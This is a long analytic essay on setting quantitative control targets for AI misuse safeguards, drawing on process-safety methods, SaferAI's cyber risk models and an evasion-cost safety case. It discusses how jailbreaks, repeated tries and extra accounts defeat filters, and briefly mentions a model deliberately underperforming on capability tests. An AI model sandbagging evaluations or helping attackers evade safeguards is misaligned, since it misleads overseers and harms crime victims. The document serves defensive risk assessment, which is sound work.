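Most published attempts to connect integrity levels with AI concern AI that performs a safety function inside a machine. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the usual methods can set a SIL for such a system, because hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box. A self-driving system would need a SIL, and an assistance system that a human can always override normally would not. This seems right for setting the level, which depends on what happens when the system fails. But it doesn't help show that a neural network has reached that level, because an engineer then has to examine how the network was built. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) addresses this problem and argues for tests on inputs unlike those in the training data.

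The standards have been slow to address AI. *AI at work* (2021) found that IEC 61508 did not consider the specifics of AI systems, and that a joint international committee was drafting a separate technical report on AI. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still judges that current standards do not fully address AI. It also says that railways do not yet use AI in functions that need the higher safety integrity levels.

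*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) carries out a LOPA for a plant with an AI component and calculates an accident probability of one in ten million. It compares the LOPA with a Bayesian network, which models how one failure affects the chance of another, and favors the network because it can include the causes of human and AI failure. But the AI failures in its data include failed sensors, power cuts and lost network connections, which engineers understood long before AI. The LOPA also gives the plant's ordinary control system a PFD of 0.01, which IEC 61511 would allow only if the company had built the control system to that standard.

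Pairing KRIs with KCIs needs the opposite arrangement, in which the AI model is the hazard and the layers surround it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to this arrangement. It claims that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and it multiplies the miss rates of four layers around a generative model. It warns that the product is valid only if the layers fail independently.

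### Faults that people search for

A plant can estimate the PFD of a relief valve from records of similar valves that worked under similar conditions. Once the plant is running, its engineers log each failure and recalculate the PFD, over a working life that Lundteigen puts at 10 to 30 years or more. An AI developer may replace both the model and its filters within months, which leaves little time to build up a record. British regulators told fuel depots to treat manufacturers' data with care because the figures may come from an idealised environment, and an AI developer's own tests may have the same problem.

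Attackers choose their inputs, and more data would not solve that problem. Whether a relief valve sticks does not depend on whether anyone would profit from it, but a criminal group will try different wordings until one gets past the filter, then use it again and perhaps sell it. A jailbreak therefore behaves much more like a systematic fault than a random one. IEC conceded that engineers often cannot quantify systematic faults, and the standards control them mainly through requirements on design and testing. The PFD is thus least informative about the most important failures of AI safeguards.

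*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites tests in which leading language models, without a dedicated monitor, failed to notice 12.24% of requests outside their permitted domain. When testers altered the requests to deceive the models, the share rose to 70.72%. In LOPA terms, the risk reduction factor fell from about 8 to 1.4. In an illustrative example of a caregiver robot, the paper gives the layer that should catch such requests a 90% chance of success, assuming a purpose-built monitor and no attacker. The 90% figure is reasonable for showing how the mathematics works, but a developer could not use it as a KCI for criminal misuse.

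The unit of demand is also a problem. A chatbot's filter checks every request, so it operates continuously, and under the standards it would be rated by dangerous failures per hour rather than by probability of failure on demand. Suppose criminals send 1,000 dangerous requests a year and the filter misses 1% of them. At a plant, a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 would fall within safety integrity level 1. For the filter, it means ten failures a year, or about 0.001 an hour, more than 100 times the highest rate level 1 allows.

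This comparison makes the filter look somewhat worse than it is, since a single answered request rarely makes a crime succeed. A developer could instead treat a criminal group's whole campaign as one demand. If capable groups tried less than once a year, the PFD would again be the right measure, and would measure the chance that a campaign gets the help it needs. That chance is close to the leak fraction needed for the pairing. But the developer could no longer estimate it by counting blocked requests, and would have to pay testers to act out entire campaigns.

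Even then, the frequency and the PFD would not be independent. LOPA multiplies them on the assumption that better protection does not change how often an initiating event, such as a stuck valve, occurs. With AI misuse, a strong filter may persuade criminals to use another company's model, and news of a jailbreak may attract groups that would not otherwise have tried.

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies for managing risk when good probabilities aren't available. A designer can make a system stronger than seems necessary, arrange for it to fail safely, divide it into compartments so that damage can't spread, or use game theory to anticipate an opponent. These are sensible ways to build safeguards, and plants use several of them, but a developer can't use them to determine when it has done enough, which is the purpose of a KCI threshold.

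The process industries have also had to deal with deliberate attacks. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required companies to consider human error, maintenance, start-up and shutdown in their hazard analysis, but did not list sabotage. The 2016 edition added a requirement to assess the security of the protective system. Engineers find the details in IEC 62443, a separate family of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Its security levels depend on the attacker's skill, resources and motivation, and range from resisting casual or accidental misuse to resisting a well-funded group with expert knowledge of the plant. These levels carry no probability of failure, so a company can't use them as factors in a LOPA calculation. The RAND security levels in SaferAI's Cybench example have the same limitation.

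## Calculating how effective the safeguards must be

The ransom case has so far relied on an invented pre-safeguard risk of 4% a year, and the control target follows from that figure. A real developer would have to estimate the pre-safeguard risk with a risk model. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published a method for building such models, along with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

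### Estimating risk with no safeguards in place

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps. The modeller picks representative scenarios, breaks each into factors, and estimates the factors for a world without useful AI. They then choose KRIs, estimate how the factors change as the KRIs rise, and combine the estimates into an overall risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, which range from an amateur altering the bank details on an invoice to a state's best hacking unit stealing missile designs.

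In every scenario, the expected yearly loss is the product of four factors: the number of groups that would try the attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. In a hypothetical case where ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $2 million a year.

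One of the nine scenarios is close to the ransom case. A gang of about ten people with about $1 million in resources breaks into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in their public-facing software. It copies and encrypts the data and hopes for a ransom of around $100,000. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, and the researchers took the steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which avoids some of the error from multiplying separately estimated chances.

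In the model, the gang without AI has a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges on the network, 65% of moving to other machines, 80% of deploying the ransomware and about 30% of getting paid. Multiplying these gives about an 11% chance of completing all four steps, before counting the chance of breaking in. Where attackers can try several routes to the same goal, the model calculates the chance that at least one works. If two independent routes have 30% and 20% chances of success, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

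The no-AI figures come from police, security companies and the press, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. They are uncertain. For example, the number of gangs of this type that attack small companies is most likely 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. A specialist reviewed each model. To test one reviewer, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer, but it suggests that the review can catch gross errors.

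To connect the factors to a KRI, the researchers used tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate each factor for criminals with full access to that model. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five tasks of rising difficulty. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again, a procedure known as a modified Delphi study.

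The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because one scenario can take weeks or months of an expert's time, the nine gave estimates only for the ransomware scenario involving smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

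The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The output is a spread of possible yearly losses, which a developer can summarise by its average or, to be cautious, by a higher value.

### What the nine models found

The main comparison used the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Access to AI at that level raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI could already personalise emails and research their recipients. An AI able to solve every task on both benchmarks would raise the estimates significantly further.

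None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, apparently because a lack of infrastructure and fear of the police also limit how often gangs attack. In the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the simulated experts doubted that AI would help much with moving through a well-segmented network or getting payment from a victim with good backups.

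In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with AI than without it. This may be a real effect, since clumsy AI tools might slow experts down. But Murray and colleagues also suspect an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates had, which removes high values and lowers the average. Taken literally, the lower estimates would mean that these scenarios need no safeguards, but that conclusion would be rash.

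Human experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, and their estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower, and these differences compounded when multiplied through the risk model. The humans' answers weren't fully reliable either, as one expert put a factor at a third of its no-AI baseline and another gave identical answers for every level of task difficulty.

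Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Where the estimates are likely to be wrong

The models estimate expected loss, an average over many possible years, while the tolerance in SaferAI's Cybench example limits the chance of losing more than $500 million. It is hard to convert one into the other because the same expected loss can arise in different ways. An expected loss of $5 million a year could come from fifty ransoms of $100,000 every year or from a 1% annual chance of a single $500 million disaster, and only the disaster would count against the tolerance. A developer with such a tolerance would also need to estimate how the damage is distributed.

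Experts also estimate the worst attacks least well. The study asked them for ranges around the average damage, and an expert who pictures a typical attack may leave out the rare, enormous ones. If one attack in a thousand does a thousand times the usual damage, it doubles the average. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates risk for this reason and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

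Another weakness is that the number of attackers doesn't rise with the chance of success, although easier crime would presumably attract more criminals. Suppose AI is equally likely to produce 10 gangs with a 10% success rate or 30 gangs with a 30% rate, and each gang attacks once a year. Multiplying the averages gives 20 × 0.2, or four successful attacks a year. The correct average is five, because the first case has one success and the second has nine. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time captures part of this effect, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about others. However, this method doesn't model how criminals respond to a higher chance of success.

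The nine scenarios don't cover all cyber risk either. Experts could give credible estimates only for narrowly defined attacks, so the researchers chose detail over breadth. A developer whose risk tolerance covers all cyber misuse would have to estimate what share of the total risk its scenarios represent. If they represented half of it and the safeguards worked equally well on the rest, a control target derived from the scenarios alone would leave total risk at twice the tolerance.

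All the estimates also depend on the same capability tests. If testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, the risk estimates for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that modelling this possibility explicitly would matter more than any other parameter. The cyber models also leave out defenders who use AI to improve their own security, which pushes their risk estimates up.

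The choice of benchmarks is also a weakness. In an online discussion of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, someone who seems to be from the team calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation". Some experts had complained that the task they were shown had little to do with the attack step they were estimating. The other commenter suspected it would be better to describe an actual AI model to the experts in detail and ask them about the step directly. That might well give better answers for the current model, but the developer would have to repeat the exercise for every new model and would have no KRI threshold to plan around.

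Better evidence could come from uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI. RAND conducted one for the UK AI Security Institute, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which focuses on attackers below expert level. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose registering their predictions before the results of such studies are published, so that the results can prove the predictions wrong. But uplift studies can test only AI that exists, and nobody can recruit a state's top hackers for a realistic trial. Like SaferAI's work, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* converts capability tests into risk estimates using thin evidence. It rates all its estimates as highly uncertain because of its small sample and fragmentary evidence.

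### From a yearly rate to a required effectiveness

All nine models assume that criminals have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so they estimate risk before safeguards. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because jailbreaks still worked on frontier models in 2025, which suggested that determined attackers could get past them. They propose that a later version multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This probability is close to the leak fraction, and a developer can calculate its largest acceptable value.

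Let *r* be the average number of harmful events a year without safeguards. In the ransom case, an event would be an AI-enabled attack that costs more than $500 million. Let *L* be the leak fraction, so that with safeguards the average falls to *rL*. If the events are independent and occur at a steady rate, the chance of a year with no event is exp(−*rL*), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

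1 − exp(−*rL*)

This must not exceed the tolerance, *T*. Solving for the leak fraction gives:

*L* ≤ −ln(1 − *T*) / *r*

For a tolerance of 1% a year, the numerator is 0.01005, so the permitted leak is almost exactly 1% divided by *r*. Control effectiveness is one minus the leak. All the rates in this table are illustrative.

| Events a year without safeguards (*r*) | Chance of at least one in a year | Largest permitted leak | Required effectiveness |
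|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.9% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The top row is roughly the original ransom case, where dividing the 1% tolerance by the 4% risk was accurate enough. For more frequent events, that shortcut sets the limit too high. At one event a year, dividing 1% by 63% gives an acceptable leak of 1.6%, but the correct limit is 1.0%. The targets in the last column are also further apart than they look, because safeguards that are 99% effective let through a fifth as much risk as safeguards that are 95% effective.

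An error in the risk estimate causes an error in the required effectiveness. The human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten on some estimates. If a developer can't tell whether *r* is 0.1 or 1, the required effectiveness could be 90% or 99%. The developer should average the two rates rather than the two percentages. If both rates are equally likely, the average is 0.55 events a year, which requires about 98.2% effectiveness.

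The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful for cybercrime, where a newly discovered software flaw or a newly published jailbreak can set off many attacks at once. If events cluster, more years have no events for the same average number, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one event in a year. But the bad years are worse, and a tolerance based only on whether an event occurs does not account for that.

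A developer can avoid this assumption by stating its tolerance as an expected loss, the quantity that SaferAI's cyber models report:

*L* ≤ tolerated expected loss / pre-safeguard expected loss

Suppose an unprotected model would cause an expected $100 million of losses a year, and the developer tolerates $5 million. The leak can then be at most 5%, so the safeguards must be at least 95% effective. This matches the second row of the table if every event costs $500 million, because 0.2 events a year would cost $100 million on average and a 1% chance of one would cost an expected $5 million. The expected-loss version counts a steady run of small ransoms as equally bad as a rare disaster with the same expected loss. A developer that cares most about disasters would need a separate limit on them.

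### Risk that exists without the model

Only the added risk of ransom attacks, often called marginal risk, belongs in the formula. This is the increase due to AI, whereas the absolute risk also includes attacks that would happen without any AI. Suppose that large ransom attacks would happen 0.3 times a year without AI and 0.5 times a year with an unprotected AI model. Perfect safeguards would bring the rate back to 0.3, which still means a 26% chance of at least one attack each year, so no developer could meet a 1% tolerance for the absolute risk. The added rate is 0.2 attacks a year, so meeting a 1% tolerance for the added risk requires safeguards that are 95% effective.

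Murray and colleagues report their results as multiples of the risk without AI, so a developer has to subtract that baseline before using them. If AI multiplies a risk by 1.5, a third of the total is risk added by AI.

The baseline also affects how much risk a partial safeguard removes. Suppose an attack has two steps, which succeed 30% and 40% of the time without AI and 60% of the time each with it. The whole attack succeeds 12% of the time without AI and 36% with it, an increase of 24 percentage points. If a filter blocks all help with the first step, the criminals must rely on their own skill for that step, and the attack succeeds 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). The increase shrinks to 6 points, so the leak fraction is a quarter, even though the filter works perfectly on the requests it covers. A developer can find the steps where blocking help removes the most risk only if its risk model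 covers each step separately.

SaferAI's baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. A developer could choose a more convenient baseline that includes its competitors' products. If a rival's model already accounted for 0.15 of the 0.2 added attacks a year, the developer could claim that its own model adds only 0.05 and that 80% effectiveness is enough. This is somewhat reasonable for a single release decision, because criminals who can already use the rival's model gain little from a second one. But if two companies each included the other's model in their baseline, both could claim to add almost nothing while together they added the full 0.2. A control target therefore means little unless the developer states its baseline.

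### Safeguards that fail together

A developer that needs to stop 99% of attacks might hope to do so with two safeguards that each stop 90%, such as refusal training and an output filter. If their failures are independent, 10% of attacks get past the refusal training and the filter misses 10% of those, so 1% of attacks get past both.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared. An attacker might write in an unusual code that neither the model nor the filter recognises as a harmful request. Of the 10% of attacks that each safeguard misses, 1 percentage point gets past both for this common reason and 9 points are separate. The leak becomes:

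0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0181

That is about 1.8%, nearly double the target. At one event a year before safeguards, the yearly risk is also about 1.8%.

Adding a third safeguard of the same quality would still miss the target if the shared failures defeat it too. The three layers would leak 1% plus 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 1.07%, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. Adding more similar layers can't bring the leak below 1%, because the shared failures defeat them all. To meet the target with two layers, the developer would have to raise the effectiveness of each to about 93.5%, or find a second safeguard that fails for different reasons.

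The developer therefore can't calculate its KCI by multiplying separate test scores. It has to test the safeguards together, or at least test the second on attacks that got past the first. In the example, the filter misses 10% of all attacks but 18% of those that got past the refusals. Even 18% might be too optimistic, because criminals will look for attacks that get past both safeguards, and a tester who samples attacks at random will only occasionally find one.

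### One request or a whole campaign

A filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests may seem to meet a 99% target. But *r* counts harmful events, and a gang that wants to cause one can ask more than once. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If a filter blocks 99% of requests and a gang needs only one answer, 100 independent tries give the gang a 63% chance of getting it, compared with 1% for a single try. If there would be an average of one event a year without safeguards, the chance of at least one event in a year would then be about 47%. To keep the gang's chance of getting an answer to 1% over 100 tries, the filter would have to block about 99.99% of requests.

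Real attempts aren't independent. If the filter's mistakes depended entirely on the subject of the request, all 100 versions would succeed or fail together, and the leak would stay at 1%. If the gang learned from each refusal, its later attempts would be more likely to work, and the leak could exceed 63%. The block rate per request therefore isn't enough to estimate the leak, even roughly.

It also leaves out safeguards that shorten a campaign. If the developer closed an account after five suspicious requests, the chance of success on that account would be about 5%. A gang that could open 20 accounts would still get 100 tries, so the effect of the ban would depend on the identity checks. The block rate can also understate how well the safeguards work. If the gang needed five separate answers and had to get each one past the filter independently, 100 tries would be enough only about 0.3% of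 the time. A jailbreak that worked on every question would remove that protection.

A KCI should therefore measure how often whole campaigns succeed, and it should specify the attackers' skill, time and number of accounts. The effort an attack requires is also a possible measure of a safeguard. The developer must also weight campaigns by the harm they would do, because the leak fraction is a share of risk. Suppose skilled gangs run 10% of campaigns and amateurs run the rest, and the safeguards let through 50% of the gangs' campaigns and 1% of the amateurs'. About 6% of all campaigns then succeed, but if the gangs account for 80% of the pre-safeguard risk, the leak fraction is about 40%.

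### Doubt about the safeguards themselves

So far the calculations have treated the leak as known. A developer might instead be fairly confident that its safeguards work and admit that it could be badly mistaken. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to a leak of 1% and a 10% probability to a leak of 50%, perhaps because its testers may have missed an easy jailbreak. With one harmful event a year before safeguards, the yearly risk is:

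0.9 × (1 − exp(−0.01)) + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.5)) = 0.048

The risk is about 4.8% a year, almost five times the tolerance, even though the developer's most likely estimate of the leak meets the target. More than four fifths of the risk comes from the bad case, which the developer considers unlikely. Even if the safeguards were perfect in the good case, the risk would stay within the tolerance only if the chance of the bad case were no more than about 2.5%.

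A KCI that gives only a single best estimate would not show this. The developer has to report how likely it thinks the worse values are and compare the tolerance with the average risk across all possible values, weighted by probability. In this example, improving the filters enough to halve the leak in the good case would reduce the yearly risk from 4.8% to 4.4%. Evidence that halved the probability of the bad case would reduce it to 2.9%, so the developer would do better to spend its next month looking for the jailbreak its testers may have missed.

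## Measuring safeguards by the effort needed to evade them

A developer can measure how well safeguards withstand a whole attack campaign by how long the campaign takes. An attacker who needs another 40 days to get past the safeguards may give up, but one who needs another hour almost certainly won't. A block rate per request doesn't show this difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the success rates developers reported for prompt injection (inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards) had been falling slightly, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

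The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the problem as choosing a metric for safeguards and a threshold on that metric for a given level of risk, which amounts to choosing a KCI threshold. The post introduces one possible answer, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025), which describes how a hypothetical developer could measure the effort needed to evade safeguards and convert it into an estimate of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and their colleagues worked at AISI, MIT, the AI safety group Redwood Research and the research training programme MATS.

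### What the developer has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that its model is too weak to help an attacker much. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that safeguards keep the risk low. Clymer and colleagues wrote a control case.

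The argument follows the five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The safeguards can block harmful answers, keep attackers from getting access, or maintain the other measures over time. The *Principles* exclude protection against theft of the model, so this method can supply a KCI for deployment safeguards but not for containment.

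The attacker in the safety case is someone who works alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse attempt means this person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A ransomware gang with ten members and $1 million would need a separate analysis.

The developer has to show that the safeguarded model adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. If it already accepts the risk from a less capable model without safeguards, it could use that risk as the limit.

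### Timing the red team

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests, which should cover each stage of the path to harm in the proportions a real attacker would need. The developer withholds the set from the staff who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to it. If the real requests would spread dangerous information, the experts can substitute safer ones, but the developer then has to justify the substitution.

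The developer next pays a red team to get the model to answer the requests. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and members of the public can earn bounties. The contractors should own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. They can use any resource a novice could get, including jailbreaks for sale. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

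Some of the rules make the red team's job easier than an attacker's. Testers can start with the easiest requests, while an attacker needs answers in a useful order. Testers also learn how each answer scored and can try again, while an attacker who relied on a wrong answer would lose time. Both differences should make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

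Each tester's results form an *evasion-cost curve*, which plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. A tester who needs a third of a day for every request takes 40 days to get through 120. Another might spend five days finding a universal jailbreak and then get the remaining answers almost at once.

Account bans would interrupt this test too often, so Clymer and colleagues measure them separately. In the main test, the developer tells a tester when a ban would have happened and adds a time penalty instead. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't try. For example, if a tester spends 30 days on the requests and would have lost five accounts that each take two days to replace, the total is 40 days. GovAI's *Towards a Common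 Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations focus largely on the model's own safeguards and don't fully cover access controls and monitoring.

The test must also account for repairs to the safeguards. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas a novice would benefit from only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards during the test whenever a tester has had three requests fulfilled.

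Finally, the developer combines the curves and extrapolates from them to estimate how long evasion would take for attackers in general.

### The uplift model

An *uplift model* converts this time into risk. It needs two other estimates from experts. A *time-cost curve* gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after a certain amount of time. A *willingness-to-pay distribution* describes how much time attackers are prepared to spend. There are three time-cost curves:

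- p_none(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant.
- p_pre(*t*) is the chance with the unguarded assistant.
- p_post(*t*) is the chance with the safeguarded assistant.

Let *a* be the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a success, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers will spend. The expected yearly damage without the assistant, and with the safeguarded one, is then:

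R_none = *aD* ∫ p_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

R_post = *aD* ∫ p_post(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The uplift is the difference between them, which is the added risk that the developer compares with its tolerance:

*U* = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none contains p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a slip, because the paper defines R_none as the risk when nobody deploys the assistant. With p_pre, the formula would subtract the risk of the unguarded model, so any safeguard that worked at all would make the AI appear to reduce crime.

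The evasion-cost curve enters through one more equation. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per day with the unguarded model, and let *E*(*r*) be the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. Then:

p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Getting *r* requests answered gives an attacker the same progress with either version of the model, but takes *E*(*r*) longer with the safeguarded one.

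### A control threshold in days

Suppose an attempt takes 60 days with the unguarded model and 200 days with no AI, and anyone who works that long succeeds. At two requests a day, a user makes 120 requests in the 60 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, an attempt takes 100 days.

Suppose also that the time attackers will spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. The share who persist for at least *t* days is then exp(−*t*/30). With ten attempts a year and damage of $100 million per success, the results are as follows (all the inputs are invented):

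| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected damage a year | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 0.1% | $1.3 million | – |
| Safeguarded model | 100 | 3.6% | $36 million | $34 million |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 13.5% | $135 million | $134 million |

The safeguards let through about 26% of the added risk, the leak fraction from the earlier calculations. The exponential distribution is a simplification, since it includes people who give up within two weeks and so don't count as making an attempt. Excluding them would multiply all three shares by about 1.6 but leave the leak fraction unchanged.

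The developer can also work backwards from the damage it tolerates to a KCI threshold. If it tolerates $10 million of added damage a year, total expected damage can be at most $11.3 million, so no more than about 1.1% of attackers can persist to the end. To keep the share that low, an attempt has to take about 135 days. It takes 60 days without safeguards, so the safeguards have to add 75. The KCI threshold would be "at least 75 days of evasion for the full set of requests", and the existing safeguards, which add 40 days, would not meet it.

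The matching KRI would be the time an attempt takes with the unguarded model. If the next model cut that time from 60 days to 30, the total would still have to be 135 days, so the safeguards would need to add 105. In this simplified case, the safeguards must add one day for each day that a more capable model saves an attacker. Once they add 140 days, using the model is no quicker than working without AI, and further evasion time brings no benefit.

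Averages can make the safeguards look better than they are, because *E*(*r*) varies from person to person and the equation for p_post treats it as a single number. Suppose half of attackers could evade the safeguards in 10 days and the other half needed 70. The average would be 40 days, but 5.5% of attackers would persist to the end, compared with 3.6% if everyone needed 40. The faster half would account for most of the successes, so the developer needs to know the spread of evasion times as well as the mean.

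The least certain input is probably the attackers' patience. If their mean patience were 45 days instead of 30, safeguards that added 75 days would leave $38 million of added damage a year, nearly four times the tolerance, and the KCI threshold would rise to about 112 days. Red teams cannot measure how long someone planning mass murder would keep trying. Uplift studies could at least improve the time-cost curves, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for making such studies standard practice.

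Published measurements of evasion effort fall well short of 75 days. AISI reported in late 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In the example, another six hours would reduce the share of attackers who persist from 13.5% to 13.4%. A novice working alone might take far longer than AISI's specialist testers. But a novice might also buy or copy a specialist's jailbreak, and the safety case calls for testers who are more skilled than the attackers. Unless bans and repairs added weeks to those hours, safeguards like these would provide almost no protection in the model.

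Effort can also be measured in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a research non-profit, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by a partly automated search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200. This lower bound is within the $30,000 budget of the novice in the safety case. Automated search also makes evasion depend less on the attacker's own time, because a computer can do the searching.

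### When a universal jailbreak appears

A test before release covers only the attacks that a limited number of testers find. After release, many more people look for weaknesses, and one of them may publish a method that anyone can use. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer run the red team continuously and act within a month if risk is forecast to exceed the threshold. The developer can repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

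A simulation tested the one-month limit. Attackers start at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Each attacker keeps the progress made so far and continues at the speed the unguarded model allows. Averaged over many runs, risk started to rise soon after the jailbreak appeared and crossed the threshold three months later.

The delay exists because attempts take a long time. In the 100-day example, someone who was halfway through when the jailbreak appeared would need another 30 days, and someone who started that day would need 60. A developer that restricted access within a month would stop both.

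The three months depend on the parameters that Clymer and colleagues chose for the example, including how far below the threshold the risk started. An attacker on day 95 of 100 would need only three more days after the jailbreak, instead of five. All attackers close to the end would speed up this way, so the rate of successes in the 100-day example would immediately rise by two thirds. A developer whose risk was just under its threshold would then exceed it right away, and a one-month response would be too slow.

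The safety case requires a correction within a month of *identifying* the problem, but attackers benefit from a jailbreak as soon as they have it. If a jailbreak circulated privately for two months before the red team heard of it, and the developer then took a month to correct the problem, the full three months would be used up. The hypothetical developer therefore has its testers watch social media and black markets, and buys jailbreaks itself if their price falls to a level a novice might pay.

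### What the model assumes

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the uplift model. They concede that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk.

Three of the simulation's assumptions concern the attackers: nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, the number of attempts per year is fixed and spread evenly, and each attempt is independent of the others. A published jailbreak could violate the last two by prompting many attacks at once. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts occur. A developer could allow for an increase by assuming more attempts from the start, but would have to guess how many more.

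Another assumption is that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An AI assistant might also help an attacker choose a more damaging target, which would raise *D*, or encourage someone who would otherwise never have tried. The model leaves out both effects unless experts include them in their estimates.

The remaining two assumptions are that attackers ask the safeguarded model for the same things in the same order as they would ask an unguarded one, and that they don't benefit from more than a fixed number of answers a day. In practice, an attacker might look up the blocked answers elsewhere and use the model only for the rest. That could make an attempt faster than the red team's results suggest, since the testers had to get everything from the model. The assumed daily limit suits an attacker who spends most of the time on physical work, but it is a poor fit for hacking,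 where an AI agent may be able to carry out each step as soon as the previous one is finished.

The safety case also relies on expert judgement for most of its central claims: that the requests are representative, that the parameters are cautious, and that the model can't cause serious harm by any other route. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution about conclusions that depend on its details, but they still consider an uncertain model generally more useful than none. Making every estimate pessimistic does not fully solve the problem, because repeated false alarms burden companies for no benefit.

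### Threats outside its reach

The method is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, because the evasion time then depends on a few answers and one lucky attempt may provide them all. It is also hard where there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a harmful task that is especially easy to get help with. If the red team can't get the model to help with that task, it probably can't get help with the others, although the developer would need evidence for this too.

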